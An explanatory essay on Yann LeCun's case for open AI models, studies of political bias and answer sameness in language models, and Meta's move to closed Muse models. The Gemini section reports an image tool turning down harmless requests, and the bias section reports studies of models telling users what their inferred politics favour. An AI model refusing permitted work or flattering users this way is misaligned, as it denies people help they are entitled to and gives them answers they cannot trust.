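# Yann LeCun's case for open AI platforms and Meta's move toward closed frontier models

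## The 2024 interview, the Gemini controversy and what "open" means

Yann LeCun is a French-born computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They won it for their research on deep learning (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), the method behind today's AI models. In March 2024, when LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that people would soon get most of their information through AI assistants. He said no assistant could be free of bias, so people needed a wide variety of them, which he thought only open models could make possible.

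At the time, Meta let anyone download its main language models, but it has since begun to keep its strongest ones closed. Whether that change weakens LeCun's argument depends partly on how much influence he had over Meta's releases and partly on what "open" originally meant.

### LeCun's position at Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and controlling shareholder, recruited LeCun from New York University in 2013 to run a new research lab, FAIR. LeCun's first question about the job was whether the company would open-source its work, according to *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024). He gave up the directorship in 2018 (Fortune, 2025) and stayed on as chief AI scientist. By the time of the interview, Joelle Pineau was running FAIR, and a separate team under Ahmad Al-Dahle was responsible for getting AI into Meta's apps. LeCun, Pineau and Al-Dahle all reported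 to the chief product officer. LeCun was famous and took part in the discussions, but he did not decide what Meta released.

The release of Llama 2 in July 2023 shows how this worked in practice. Meta had offered its first Llama language model, released in February 2023, only to researchers who applied for access, but someone leaked the whole model online within weeks. Developers liked it so much that they wrote to Meta's leaders asking for a proper release, which the leaders then debated in weekly calls. Goldman reports that LeCun and Pineau wanted the next version to be open, while other executives asked how Meta could ever charge for a product it had given away and what the legal consequences would be if someone used it for hacking. LeCun told the story again in 2026, in an appearance covered in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, and this time named the chief technology officer, Andrew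 Bosworth, as his ally. In both accounts, Zuckerberg made the decision. In the 2026 version, he announced that Llama 2 would be open and told the others to work out how. Both accounts rely heavily on LeCun's memory, but he had little reason to give Zuckerberg undue credit.

### How an assistant is made

Companies build assistants in stages and can influence the answers at each one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the sequence. Developers first gather an immense amount of material from the internet and clean it, removing duplicates and some harmful content. Pre-training follows and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During this stage, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and each error leads to small adjustments in its weights, the numbers that set the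 strength of the connections inside its network. The result is the base model, which is the expensive part. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

A base model is good at continuing text but not at answering questions. Developers make it behave like an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. In the interview, LeCun explained two ways of doing this (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). In the simpler one, people write good answers and the model trains on them. In the other, people rate several answers to the same question, and the developer trains a small second network, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The developer then adjusts the main model until it produces answers that the reward model scores highly. Whoever instructs the raters therefore has considerable influence over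 the assistant's tone, which requests it refuses and how it handles disputed subjects.

In the last stage, the company turns the model into a product by putting it behind a chat window, connecting it to web search and other tools, and adding filters that block certain requests or replies. The company usually also writes standing instructions that go to the model with each question, and it can have software reword the question before the model receives it. None of this alters the weights, so the company can change it quickly.

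Outsiders who have only the finished product can change almost none of this, but with the weights they can fine-tune the model again and replace or remove its instructions and filters. The base model still reflects the original choice of training data, though, and more fine-tuning may hide that influence without removing it. This matters for LeCun's proposal because he wanted many groups to build on base models that only a few companies could afford to make.

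### Closed, open-weight and open source

The owner of a closed model lets outsiders use it only through a website, an app or a paid programming interface. Time explained in an article on Llama that this allows the owner to protect its intellectual property, monitor how people use the model and block those who abuse it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so the developer gives up that supervision and cannot recall the copies.

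"Open source" is a stricter term that comes from software. After the interview, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, published a version for AI. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition does not require all the data itself, because some cannot legally be shared, but the developer must still describe that data fully.

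LeCun called Llama 2 open source throughout the interview, as Meta did. By this standard it was an open-weight model. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* let people use, copy, modify and redistribute the model without paying. But a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out needed a separate licence, which Meta could refuse at its sole discretion. The agreement also barred everyone from using Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model. An attached policy banned many uses, including military work, operating critical infrastructure and anything to do with controlled substances.

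The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* bases its objection on two long-standing rules: an open source licence may not discriminate between persons or groups, or between fields of use. The 700 million threshold breaks the first rule and the list of forbidden uses breaks the second. The second rule exists because nobody can tell in advance where a technology will be useful. The core of Linux ended up in medical devices and rockets, and a ban on use in critical infrastructure might block equally good uses of a language model. Meta also did not release the training data, so Llama 2 would fail the newer definition of open source AI as well.

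Meta's later *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) kept the user threshold but replaced the flat ban on using Llama to improve other models with a requirement that anyone distributing such a model begin its name with "Llama". With Llama 4, Meta withheld the rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals and companies based in the European Union. That is awkward for LeCun's case, which he had made partly by appealing to the French government's worries.

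Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, dismissed the complaint about the label. He told Goldman that it reminded him of people who insist that only vinyl counts as good music, and said that only a handful of scientific and low-performing models would meet the strict definition. The Open Source Initiative continued to object, and in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* it asked its readers to call on Zuckerberg and LeCun to change the terms. LeCun's own wording has since loosened a little. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he began to say "open source AI platforms" and corrected himself to "open AI platforms". Meta released a smaller model in August 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

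For most of LeCun's purposes, the strict definition probably matters less than the Initiative suggests. A group that wanted to teach Llama 2 the languages of India needed the weights and permission to change them, and Meta provided both. LeCun's case is weaker on dependence on Meta, which wrote the terms and changed them with new versions. A group that had already downloaded Llama 2 could keep using it unless it broke the terms or sued Meta over intellectual property in the model, but the licence didn't oblige Meta to publish a successor.

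### The Gemini images

Fridman raised the subject of bias because of a recent embarrassment at Google. The company had renamed its chatbot from Bard to Gemini on 8 February 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024). At about the same time, it had added a feature that generated images, including images of people. Users soon began posting the results of ordinary historical prompts. Gizmodo (2024) described Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, along with an apparent refusal to produce images of white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*.

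A day later, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature, which ran on the image model Imagen 2, to avoid some known failings of earlier image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. Google also wanted the feature to suit users all over the world, so it tuned it to show a range of people. Someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, probably does not want to see only one ethnicity.

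The tuning for variety made no exception for requests where variety was plainly a mistake, such as those for people in a particular historical setting, and this accounts for the Vikings. The model also became far more cautious over time than Google had intended and turned down harmless requests as if they were sensitive, which presumably accounts for at least some of the refusals.

Raghavan did not specify what "tuned" meant. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* reported that the chatbot was rewriting users' requests to make the pictures more diverse. If so, at least part of the problem came from the product built around the model rather than from the model's weights, and an outsider running the same weights would not have had the rewriting step.

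Fridman wrongly attributed the images to "Gemini 1.5" rather than to the image feature in the Gemini app. Google's chief executive, Pichai, and the head of its AI lab, Hassabis, had announced Gemini 1.5 in *Our next-generation model* in mid-February, as a limited preview for developers and business customers. Fridman also brought up a refusal to discuss or depict the "Tank Man" photograph from Tiananmen Square, on which LeCun had commented online. Raghavan's post does not mention that case, so attributing it to the same excess of caution would be a guess.

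Meta's image generator made similar errors. On 1 March 2024, a week after Google's apology, reporters tried similar requests on Imagine, the generator inside Instagram and Facebook messages. According to Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024), it produced Black popes and a racially mixed group of American founding fathers. A request for people in American colonial times produced a group of Asian women, and one for professional American football players produced only women. Imagine would not make pictures for some words, including "Nazi" and "slave". Meta did not immediately comment. These requests are too few to show how often such errors occurred, but they show that the problem was not unique to Google. They also show that publishing Llama's weights had not given Meta any special skill at setting the defaults of its own products.

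### What LeCun thought had gone wrong

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman suggested that most people in technology lean left and that this shows when they try to remove bias from a model. He asked whether LeCun had seen that happen, and LeCun said no. LeCun attributed the problem to the customers, because "a big company cannot afford to offend too many people". He said such a company tries to make its products safe, whatever that means, and can easily overdo it. Whichever way it adjusts the system, some group will complain of bias. If it goes too far, the output stops being factual, which is how LeCun explained the Nazi soldiers.

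Fridman then read out a list by the investor Marc Andreessen of the pressures that spoil big companies' AI products. It began with internal activists and "employee mobs" and went on to regulators, the press and lawsuits. LeCun agreed with Andreessen about several of them, naming congressional investigations and legal liability, but did not address the activists.

Google's own account fits LeCun's explanation fairly well. The company had tried to please a worldwide audience by avoiding the familiar complaint that image generators show only one kind of person, but it provoked another complaint. The backlash also cut Google's market value by $80 billion, at least for a time, according to Axios, which cited Bloomberg. Michigan Public (2024) carried a report that Pichai told his staff the results had offended users and were "completely unacceptable".

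None of this rules out Fridman's explanation. Raghavan was writing for Google, which had good reason to present the episode as a technical slip. Meta's similar errors are consistent with both theories, because the two companies have similar customers and hire similar engineers. LeCun's decade at Meta gives his denial some weight, though he was hardly a neutral witness on his colleagues' politics.

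LeCun attributed the trouble to the size and variety of the audience, not to the staff's politics. On his account, any company serving billions of people, including Meta, will run into it whoever it hires. If the staff's politics were the cause, a company could hire different people, or a rival with other politics could do better. LeCun concluded that "the only solution that I see is diversity", meaning many assistants from many makers.

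## LeCun's argument, premise by premise

LeCun made his case for open models in about twenty minutes of the interview, moving between bias, democracy and business. In order, the argument runs:

1. No AI assistant can be unbiased in everyone's eyes.
2. Assistants will soon stand between people and most of the information they get.
3. Only a few companies can afford to train a good base model.
4. If some of the best base models are open, many other groups can fine-tune assistants of their own.
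5. People need a variety of assistants for the same reason they need a free and diverse press, so they need open platforms.

LeCun's argument relies heavily on a comparison with the press, where a slanted newspaper does limited harm if readers can buy another one. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that democracies protect free speech because they do not want all information to come from a single source, and that science also advances through disagreement.

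The argument shows that open models are one way to get variety. LeCun said they were the only way, which is true only if neither competition between closed models nor closed models that adapt to each user would provide enough variety.

His examples were mostly about language and culture. He had talked to the French government, which he said would not accept three companies on the American west coast controlling its citizens' "digital diet". A founder of the Indian technology company Infosys was funding a project to make Llama 2 speak all 22 of India's official languages. Moustapha Cissé, a former colleague at FAIR, wanted a model that spoke the local languages of Senegal, so that people could get medical information in a country with very few doctors. These examples show that people wanted to build on open models, but LeCun was describing plans rather than results.

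### Can an assistant be neutral?

LeCun accepted that training data carries society's biases and that removing them is technically hard. He thought the deeper problem was that people disagree about what bias is, so engineering could not produce a system that everyone would accept as fair. He made an exception for indisputable facts.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue more fully for the same conclusion in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They argue that the middle of the political spectrum is itself a position, and that declining to take sides favours whichever side is already stronger. Even a model that was balanced on average could lean one way in a particular answer, because its output is partly random.

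Fisher and colleagues still think developers should try for neutrality, since it can be a matter of degree, and they describe eight ways to approximate it. For example, a model can refuse a political question or set out all the reasonable views. Another of the eight, "neutrality through diversity", is close to what LeCun proposed. Users compare or choose among systems with different biases. Formally, the variance of the systems' answers to the same question has to exceed some threshold. Fisher and colleagues rate this approach well for usefulness, fairness and users' freedom, but badly for safety and clarity. It also depends on people knowing how each system leans, which companies rarely disclose.

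If neutrality comes in degrees, LeCun's argument needs more than the claim that perfect neutrality is impossible. The lack of alternatives would be much less worrying if nearly everyone found a single assistant fair enough. His argument therefore also depends on how large the bias is and whether companies can reduce it.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, who study American politics, put 30 political questions to 24 models and had 10,007 Americans compare the anonymous answers in pairs. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), they collected 180,126 ratings, and Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. An account from the Stanford Graduate School of Business adds that people saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

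This somewhat weakens LeCun's remark that "bias is in the eye of the beholder". If bias depended only on the beholder, the two parties should have seen opposite slants in the same answers. The raters also judged Google's Gemini models the most neutral, about a year after the controversy over Gemini's images, and they perceived noticeably less slant when models were simply instructed to be neutral. Companies can apparently make their models much more neutral than they were.

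The lean also appears outside American politics. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' predicted votes with real ones on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary motions. Leading models were left-leaning or centrist and showed a clear bias against right-wing conservative parties.

But a model's political position can change with the prompt. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models 1,540 questions from American opinion surveys and measured whether their answers were closer to those of Democratic or Republican respondents. All six were closer to the Democrats on most questions. They then repeated 500 of the most partisan questions, opening each prompt with "As a conservative Republican". The share of answers closer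 to the Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%, depending on the model.

Introducing oneself as a progressive Democrat changed the models' answers much less, probably because the models already treated an unidentified questioner as someone on the left. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked which answer the questioner wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. This fits LeCun's view that slant comes from trying to please an audience, except that here the model itself adjusts to each user.

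Meta says it has reduced the slant in its own models. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics and that it wanted to remove the bias. Experts cited in Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) thought this looked more like an appeal to the American right than a pursuit of neutrality. According to EMARKETER's *Meta steers Llama 4 away from left-leaning answers, loosens topic restrictions*, Meta said Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on contested political and social issues, down from 7%, but a refusal rate doesn't measure which way the model's answers lean.

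Törnberg and Schimmel's results are better evidence, and they partly support Meta. They scored the Political Compass Test, a 62-item questionnaire, from −2 (left) to +2 (right). Llama 4 Maverick averaged −0.42, and the other five models fell between −1.10 and −1.23.

There is less public evidence about Muse Spark, the closed model that followed. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as "at the frontier in avoiding ideological bias" but gives no figures. The table of contents of Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* lists no section on political slant.

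### Who makes the base models

LeCun predicted that AI would mediate "every single one" of our interactions with the digital world, and pointed to Meta's smart glasses and to search engines becoming conversational. This is an exaggeration, but his argument requires only that assistants handle a large share of what people read and ask, which seems reasonable to expect.

His claim that only a few companies could train a base model has held up less well. In mid-October 2026, Meta had just released Muse Spark Open, and another American company, Reflection, had announced its first model, Beam, but had not yet published the weights. Without those two models, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have ranked above the best Western one, according to Nathan Lambert, who follows open models in his newsletter Interconnects (*Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, 2026).

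Lambert placed Muse Spark Open somewhere above the Chinese model GLM 5.2, near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and behind GLM 5.3, released in August, and Kimi K3, released in July. He estimated that the gap between the best American and Chinese open models had shrunk by roughly half, which left the American models behind but no longer irrelevant to customers who need strong performance. He also finds that people adopt Western open models far more than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, even when the Chinese model came first, so rankings alone overstate China's influence.

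LeCun has welcomed the Chinese releases. In a July 2025 conversation with Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, recorded in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he called China's readiness to share its models "a good thing" and said that he and others in the industry had learned tricks from them. He also warned against getting all our assistants from a handful of companies in the US or China. The two views are compatible because a group in Senegal or India can alter a Chinese model once it has the weights, although the altered model would still inherit the Chinese company's choice of training data.

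That inheritance could matter for politics. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It reports in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* that they were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. This fault was common to models from one Chinese and four American companies, including makers of open-weight and closed models. Anyone with the weights could try to train the reluctance out, but they would first have to notice which subjects the model avoids.

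### From open weights to different assistants

Having many models does not guarantee a variety of answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and reported 25 of them in detail. They collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 requests. A separate program converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, which they used to calculate how similar any two answers were, with a maximum score of 1.

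The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, and OpenAI's closed GPT-4o scored 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. Jiang and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text written by other models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the numbers look more alarming than they should. Two answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so they score as similar even when the ideas differ. When the researchers compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20–32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so some of the sameness seems real. Nobody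 has collected comparable answers from people, so it is hard to tell whether the models are unusually alike.

Even so, when Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. In Jiang and colleagues' answers from 43 open-weight models, the figure was 90.2%. The gap means little because the open-weight models were older and the request was worded slightly differently. But a large supply of open models clearly did not guarantee much variety. Less common comparisons, such as time as a sculptor or a pickpocket, did turn up, and Schaeffer and colleagues could raise the measured variety just by changing the prompt.

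Both research teams tested general-purpose models as their makers released them, but LeCun was talking about assistants that separate groups have retrained on their own data. An assistant for Senegalese patients could still compare time to a river, as ChatGPT does, and yet differ from ChatGPT in every way its users care about.

Some evidence suggests that models vary politically too. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that closed models scored markedly higher on cultural progressivism than open-weight ones. Different companies make the two kinds, so openness may not be the cause.

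Open weights therefore make diversity possible, but the argument is much weaker as a prediction that diversity will follow, because somebody has to pay for the local data and the retraining, and then persuade people to use the result.

### Defaults, personalisation and polarisation

People may stay with whatever assistant comes with their phone or glasses. LeCun's description of the future began with Meta's glasses, which come with an assistant that Meta chooses. In his 2026 speech at the UN, which Belshaw transcribed, he said "people will just use the best system that's around". If so, a locally made assistant that is slightly worse will not get many users, even if it reflects their culture well.

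A partial reply is that institutions will make some of these choices. A health ministry or a publisher can pick an assistant for a particular job, and LeCun expected many open models to end up in such specialised uses. A dissatisfied minority could also switch to other assistants. But this gives people far less protection than LeCun's comparison with the press suggests, because most would still get their general information from a few large companies.

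Closed assistants can also adapt to their users, though so far only modestly. The conservative Republican in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment got different answers from closed models without anyone retraining them. Meta has tested this kind of adaptation using the preferences of about 1,950 people in the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy. Each model received basic facts about a person, such as age and education, and nine of that person's earlier choices between answers. It then had to predict which of four answers the person would prefer next. Muse Spark was correct about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and two closed competitors sometimes exceeded 45%.

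LeCun has a better reply to this objection than to the one about defaults. A personalised closed assistant varies only as far as its owner allows, and the owner can change the limits overnight. An assistant that tells conservatives what they presumably want to hear is also a poor substitute for one that conservatives have built. Fisher and colleagues make a related point, warning that systems that mirror their users may strengthen the users' existing biases. Open weights let someone other than the company control the assistant, which personalisation cannot do.

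Fridman worried that if left and right each have their own model, the technology could "divide us even more", though he thought that would be for people to sort out. LeCun answered that there have to be limits, as there are to free speech. He said open systems could have a minimum set of guardrails to keep them from being dangerous or toxic, covering "basic things that everybody would agree on", and each community could add its own.

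LeCun had in mind a future kind of AI that works towards explicit objectives and cannot act outside its guardrails. In 2025 he told Thompson that designing those objectives and guardrails was "not a solved problem". With today's open models, anyone who has the weights can try to train the safeguards away. The proposal also does not really answer Fridman, because two models could both be safe and still give their users incompatible accounts of an election.

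*AI's Political Architecture*, an essay by one of the researchers behind the American ratings study, says that competing models with different politics could be the start of either a healthy market in informed opinion or a media system that billionaires control. LeCun could fairly say that open weights make the second outcome less likely, since a group without a billionaire's backing can also build an assistant. He could add that keeping everyone on the same closed model would not prevent division if that model gives Republicans and Democrats different answers.

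### The "vast majority" forecast

LeCun told Fridman that the "vast majority" of AI systems would be built on open platforms, and called this the inevitable direction of history. He told Thompson that he expected one or two open platforms to dominate and two or three proprietary ones to serve niche markets, much as Linux runs nearly all the world's computers apart from some desktops and iPhones.

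Whether this comes true depends on what one counts. If one counts separate systems, the prediction is easy to meet, because anyone can fine-tune an open model and call the result a new one. LeCun cited millions of downloads of Llama 2 and thousands of businesses building on it, but downloads are poor evidence of use, and one popular closed assistant can reach more people than thousands of specialised ones. Because LeCun worries about people's information diet, the fairer test is whether most questions people ask assistants go to models whose weights outsiders can download and change. Lambert reports fast-growing demand for open models and rapid expansion among the companies that run them for customers. This is encouraging for LeCun, but closed models could still keep most everyday use.

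The Linux comparison also has a drawback for him. Linux runs on Google's servers, but that has not given people a wide choice of search engines. The forecast could come true, with nearly everything built on open models, and a few companies could still decide what most people see.

### Project Tapestry

At UN Open Source Week in 2026, after leaving Meta, LeCun made much the same case for diversity. He now named China alongside the United States as a source of dependence, and no longer relied on a large company to give its models away. He said he had tried to persuade Meta's leaders to play an important part in training a shared global model, but that it "didn't quite fly". After leaving, he started Project Tapestry with colleagues at the AI Alliance, a non-profit that promotes open source AI.

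The proposal is for countries, universities and companies to train one large model together without handing over their data. Each partner digitises its own cultural material and trains a copy of the model on it, using its own computers if it has them. The partners exchange the resulting weights as often as they can and combine them into a common model, in the simplest version by averaging them. They then continue training from that model. At the end, anyone can fine-tune the shared model for their own population.

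LeCun thinks such an effort could outperform the proprietary systems. He said an opening workshop in Paris in May had drawn participants from several EU countries, Britain, India, Japan, Korea, Vietnam and elsewhere. He named IBM, NVIDIA, AMD and Intel among the groups taking part. The participants supply the resources themselves. He admitted that getting everyone to cooperate would be difficult and that the project needed political support.

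If it works, Tapestry would fix a weakness in his 2024 argument, which depended on companies like Meta continuing to publish expensive models. It would also rely heavily on one shared base model, and the partners have to decide how much each contribution counts. Weighting by the amount of text would favour the languages that already dominate the internet, while equal weights could make the model worse for most of its users. LeCun expects the common model to understand everyone's values "at least at the basic level", and he leaves the rest to local fine-tuning.

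## What Meta said and did from July 2025 to October 2026

The first report that Meta might stop publishing its best models appeared in July 2025, while LeCun was still the company's chief AI scientist. For the next nine months, the evidence came from unnamed insiders and carefully worded statements. From April 2026, that evidence could be compared with finished products.

### The July 2025 report

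On 14 July 2025 the New York Times reported that leading members of Meta's new superintelligence lab had discussed dropping the company's most powerful open model, Behemoth, and developing a closed one instead. A small group that included Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had held the discussion the week before, according to OODA Loop's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Lab Is Discussing Major A.I. Strategy Changes*, which reprints the main part of the story. The Times cited two unnamed people with knowledge of the matter.

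Wang had joined Meta weeks earlier. According to Notebookcheck, Meta had invested $14.3 billion in his company, Scale AI, and hired him to lead its push towards superintelligence. The term usually means AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything, though Meta uses it loosely.

The Times had described a discussion, and Zuckerberg would still have had to approve any change, according to *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, a text BusinessGhana took from TechCrunch. Meta officially replied that its position on open source AI was "unchanged". A spokesperson said the company planned to keep releasing leading open models and had never released everything it developed.

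The spokesperson's answer was true, but it did not contradict the Times. Since Llama 2, Meta had published the weights of its main language models. The models it held back were mostly of other kinds, such as some of its speech and video generators. The spokesperson could have given the same answer if Meta had closed its best language model and published only smaller ones.

### Behemoth and the Llama 4 dispute

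Meta had announced Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, in April 2025 while still training it. The Times's sources said that Meta had since finished training the model but delayed its release because it performed poorly in internal tests. Testing reportedly stopped when the new lab started work. Notebookcheck later reported that Meta had abandoned Behemoth and that Wang's team had started over.

The smaller Llama 4 models had already embarrassed the company. Meta advertised one of them, Maverick, with a high score from LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, which developers could not download. The released version later ranked far lower. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained the models on benchmark questions. In January 2026 LeCun told the Financial Times that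 the team had "fudged" the results a little by using different versions for different tests, and that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved.

Meta could therefore drop Behemoth without changing its position on openness. The model was disappointing, and Meta could have replaced it with a better one and published that. The important decision for LeCun's argument was the later one to keep the replacement closed.

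### Zuckerberg's letter and the earnings call

Zuckerberg addressed the subject in a public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, which Meta published on 30 July 2025. Most of the letter contrasts Meta's vision of the future with one he attributed to others in the industry. Meta's vision is for everyone to have a powerful assistant that helps them pursue their own goals. Under the alternative, companies would direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, and people would live on "a dole of its output".

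Only a few lines concern openness. Zuckerberg wrote that the benefits of superintelligence should be shared as broadly as possible, but that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The wording was noticeably cooler than in the essay he had published a year earlier arguing for open source AI. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, took the new wording as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases.

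On a call with investors the same day, Zuckerberg said that Meta's thinking had not particularly changed and that he expected the company to keep sharing leading open models. He gave two reasons for holding some back. Some models were becoming too big for most outsiders to use in practice, and he wondered whether publishing those would mainly help competitors. He also said that models approaching real superintelligence would raise a different set of safety concerns.

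The letter had mentioned only safety, but Zuckerberg told investors that competition was also a concern, which makes it hard to treat Meta's eventual move to closed models as purely a safety measure. Neither statement committed him to closing anything, and he may not have decided yet.

### LeCun leaves, and Avocado

In November 2025 LeCun announced that he would leave Meta at the end of the year, after twelve years there, and start a company. He wanted to continue his research on AI that remembers, reasons, plans and learns how the physical world works. Meta was to be a partner of the new company.

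LeCun's public disagreement with Meta was over how to build advanced AI. He had argued for years that language models could not reach human-level intelligence by themselves. Meta's reorganisation had put him under Wang, whose lab was spending heavily on these models. In the Financial Times interview, LeCun said that people at Meta, perhaps including Wang, would prefer him not to tell the world that language models were a dead end for superintelligence.

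LeCun also disagreed with Meta about openness. He has described the company as "rethinking its strategy", and at the UN in 2026 he recalled failing to persuade its leaders to help train a shared global model. But the reasons he gave for leaving were about research, and wanting to pursue a different kind of AI would have been reason enough to leave even if Meta had kept publishing everything.

In December 2025 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that Meta was working on a new model, code-named Avocado, which it expected to release in the spring of 2026 and might keep closed. It also reported that Wang favoured closed models and that his team was training Avocado partly on the output of open-weight models from Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba, a technique called distillation. Meta's Llama 2 licence had forbidden other developers to do this with Llama.

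If Bloomberg was right about the training, Meta was benefiting from other companies' open models while it considered closing its own. This supports LeCun's claim that open models help everyone build better ones. It also shows why a company might prefer to keep its own models closed and use the ones its competitors publish.

### The Muse models

Meta released the new lab's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 and kept its weights closed. Bloomberg's sources had been right about both the timing and the weights. The table lists the main Muse language models released up to mid-October. Prices are per million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), with the price for text sent to the model first and the price for text it produces second.

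| Model | Released | Weights | Access, price or licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Closed | Free in Meta's apps; programming interface for selected partners |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August 2026 | Closed at first | Published on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, under the Muse Model License |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September 2026 | Closed; Meta undecided in September | $1.25 / $4.25 |
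| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | Closed | $4 / $20 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 12 October 2026 | Closed | Only for subscribers to Muse Code, Meta's coding agent |

The price of Muse Spark 1.3 comes from ApXML's *Muse Spark 1.3*. The Muse Wonder price is less certain because it comes from SnipVote's *Meta releases its first frontier model, Muse Wonder* (2026), a digest of machine-written summaries.

Meta presented Muse Spark as a fresh start after Llama, and Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break. However, Zuckerberg wrote on Meta's social network Threads that the Muse family would include new open source models. *Life After Llama*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta did not disclose Muse Spark's size, architecture, training data or training methods. Anyone who downloaded a Llama model could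 see its size and architecture.

The article also describes Meta's plan to put Muse Spark into WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and its smart glasses. LeCun had cited those glasses in 2024 when he described how assistants would come to mediate everything people see, and their assistant would now run on a model that nobody outside Meta could inspect or change.

Meta then competed on price. When it released the Muse Spark 1.1 update, Zuckerberg complained that other labs' pricing "is very extreme and has very high margins", according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. Cheap access lets more people use a model, but it doesn't help groups that want to retrain one.

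### The August essay

On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg published an essay of more than 6,000 words arguing against concentrated control of AI. Meta released Muse Glimmer alongside it, a small open-weight model with about 30 billion parameters, or individual weights. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that Meta also promised to publish the weights of the stronger Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks. Meta had launched that model with closed weights five days before the essay.

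The essay set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models. According to Ars Technica, both companies had lobbied the American government for help against large-scale distillation. The essay was part of a wider publicity campaign that, according to Fortune (2026), stressed competition with China.

Zuckerberg and LeCun both objected to a few companies controlling technology that everyone will depend on, and both offered open models as part of the answer, but they differed about who should have control instead. LeCun wanted countries, language communities and professions to build their own assistants. From the 2025 letter onwards, Zuckerberg promised a "personal superintelligence" for each individual. In the letter he described an assistant that "knows us deeply" and runs on devices such as glasses that can see and hear what the wearer does. Meta could fit such an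 assistant closely to each user and still keep control of it, so having one would not resolve LeCun's worry about who controls people's information diet.

The two men also saw China differently. LeCun had welcomed Chinese open models and warned against depending on either China or the United States. According to Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, Meta made openness a matter of national competition, and Wang said in October that most of the world's AI would run on open models and that these should be American. Wang's forecast is nearly the same as LeCun's, but a developer in Senegal needs good weights and a permissive licence, and has no obvious reason to care whether they are American.

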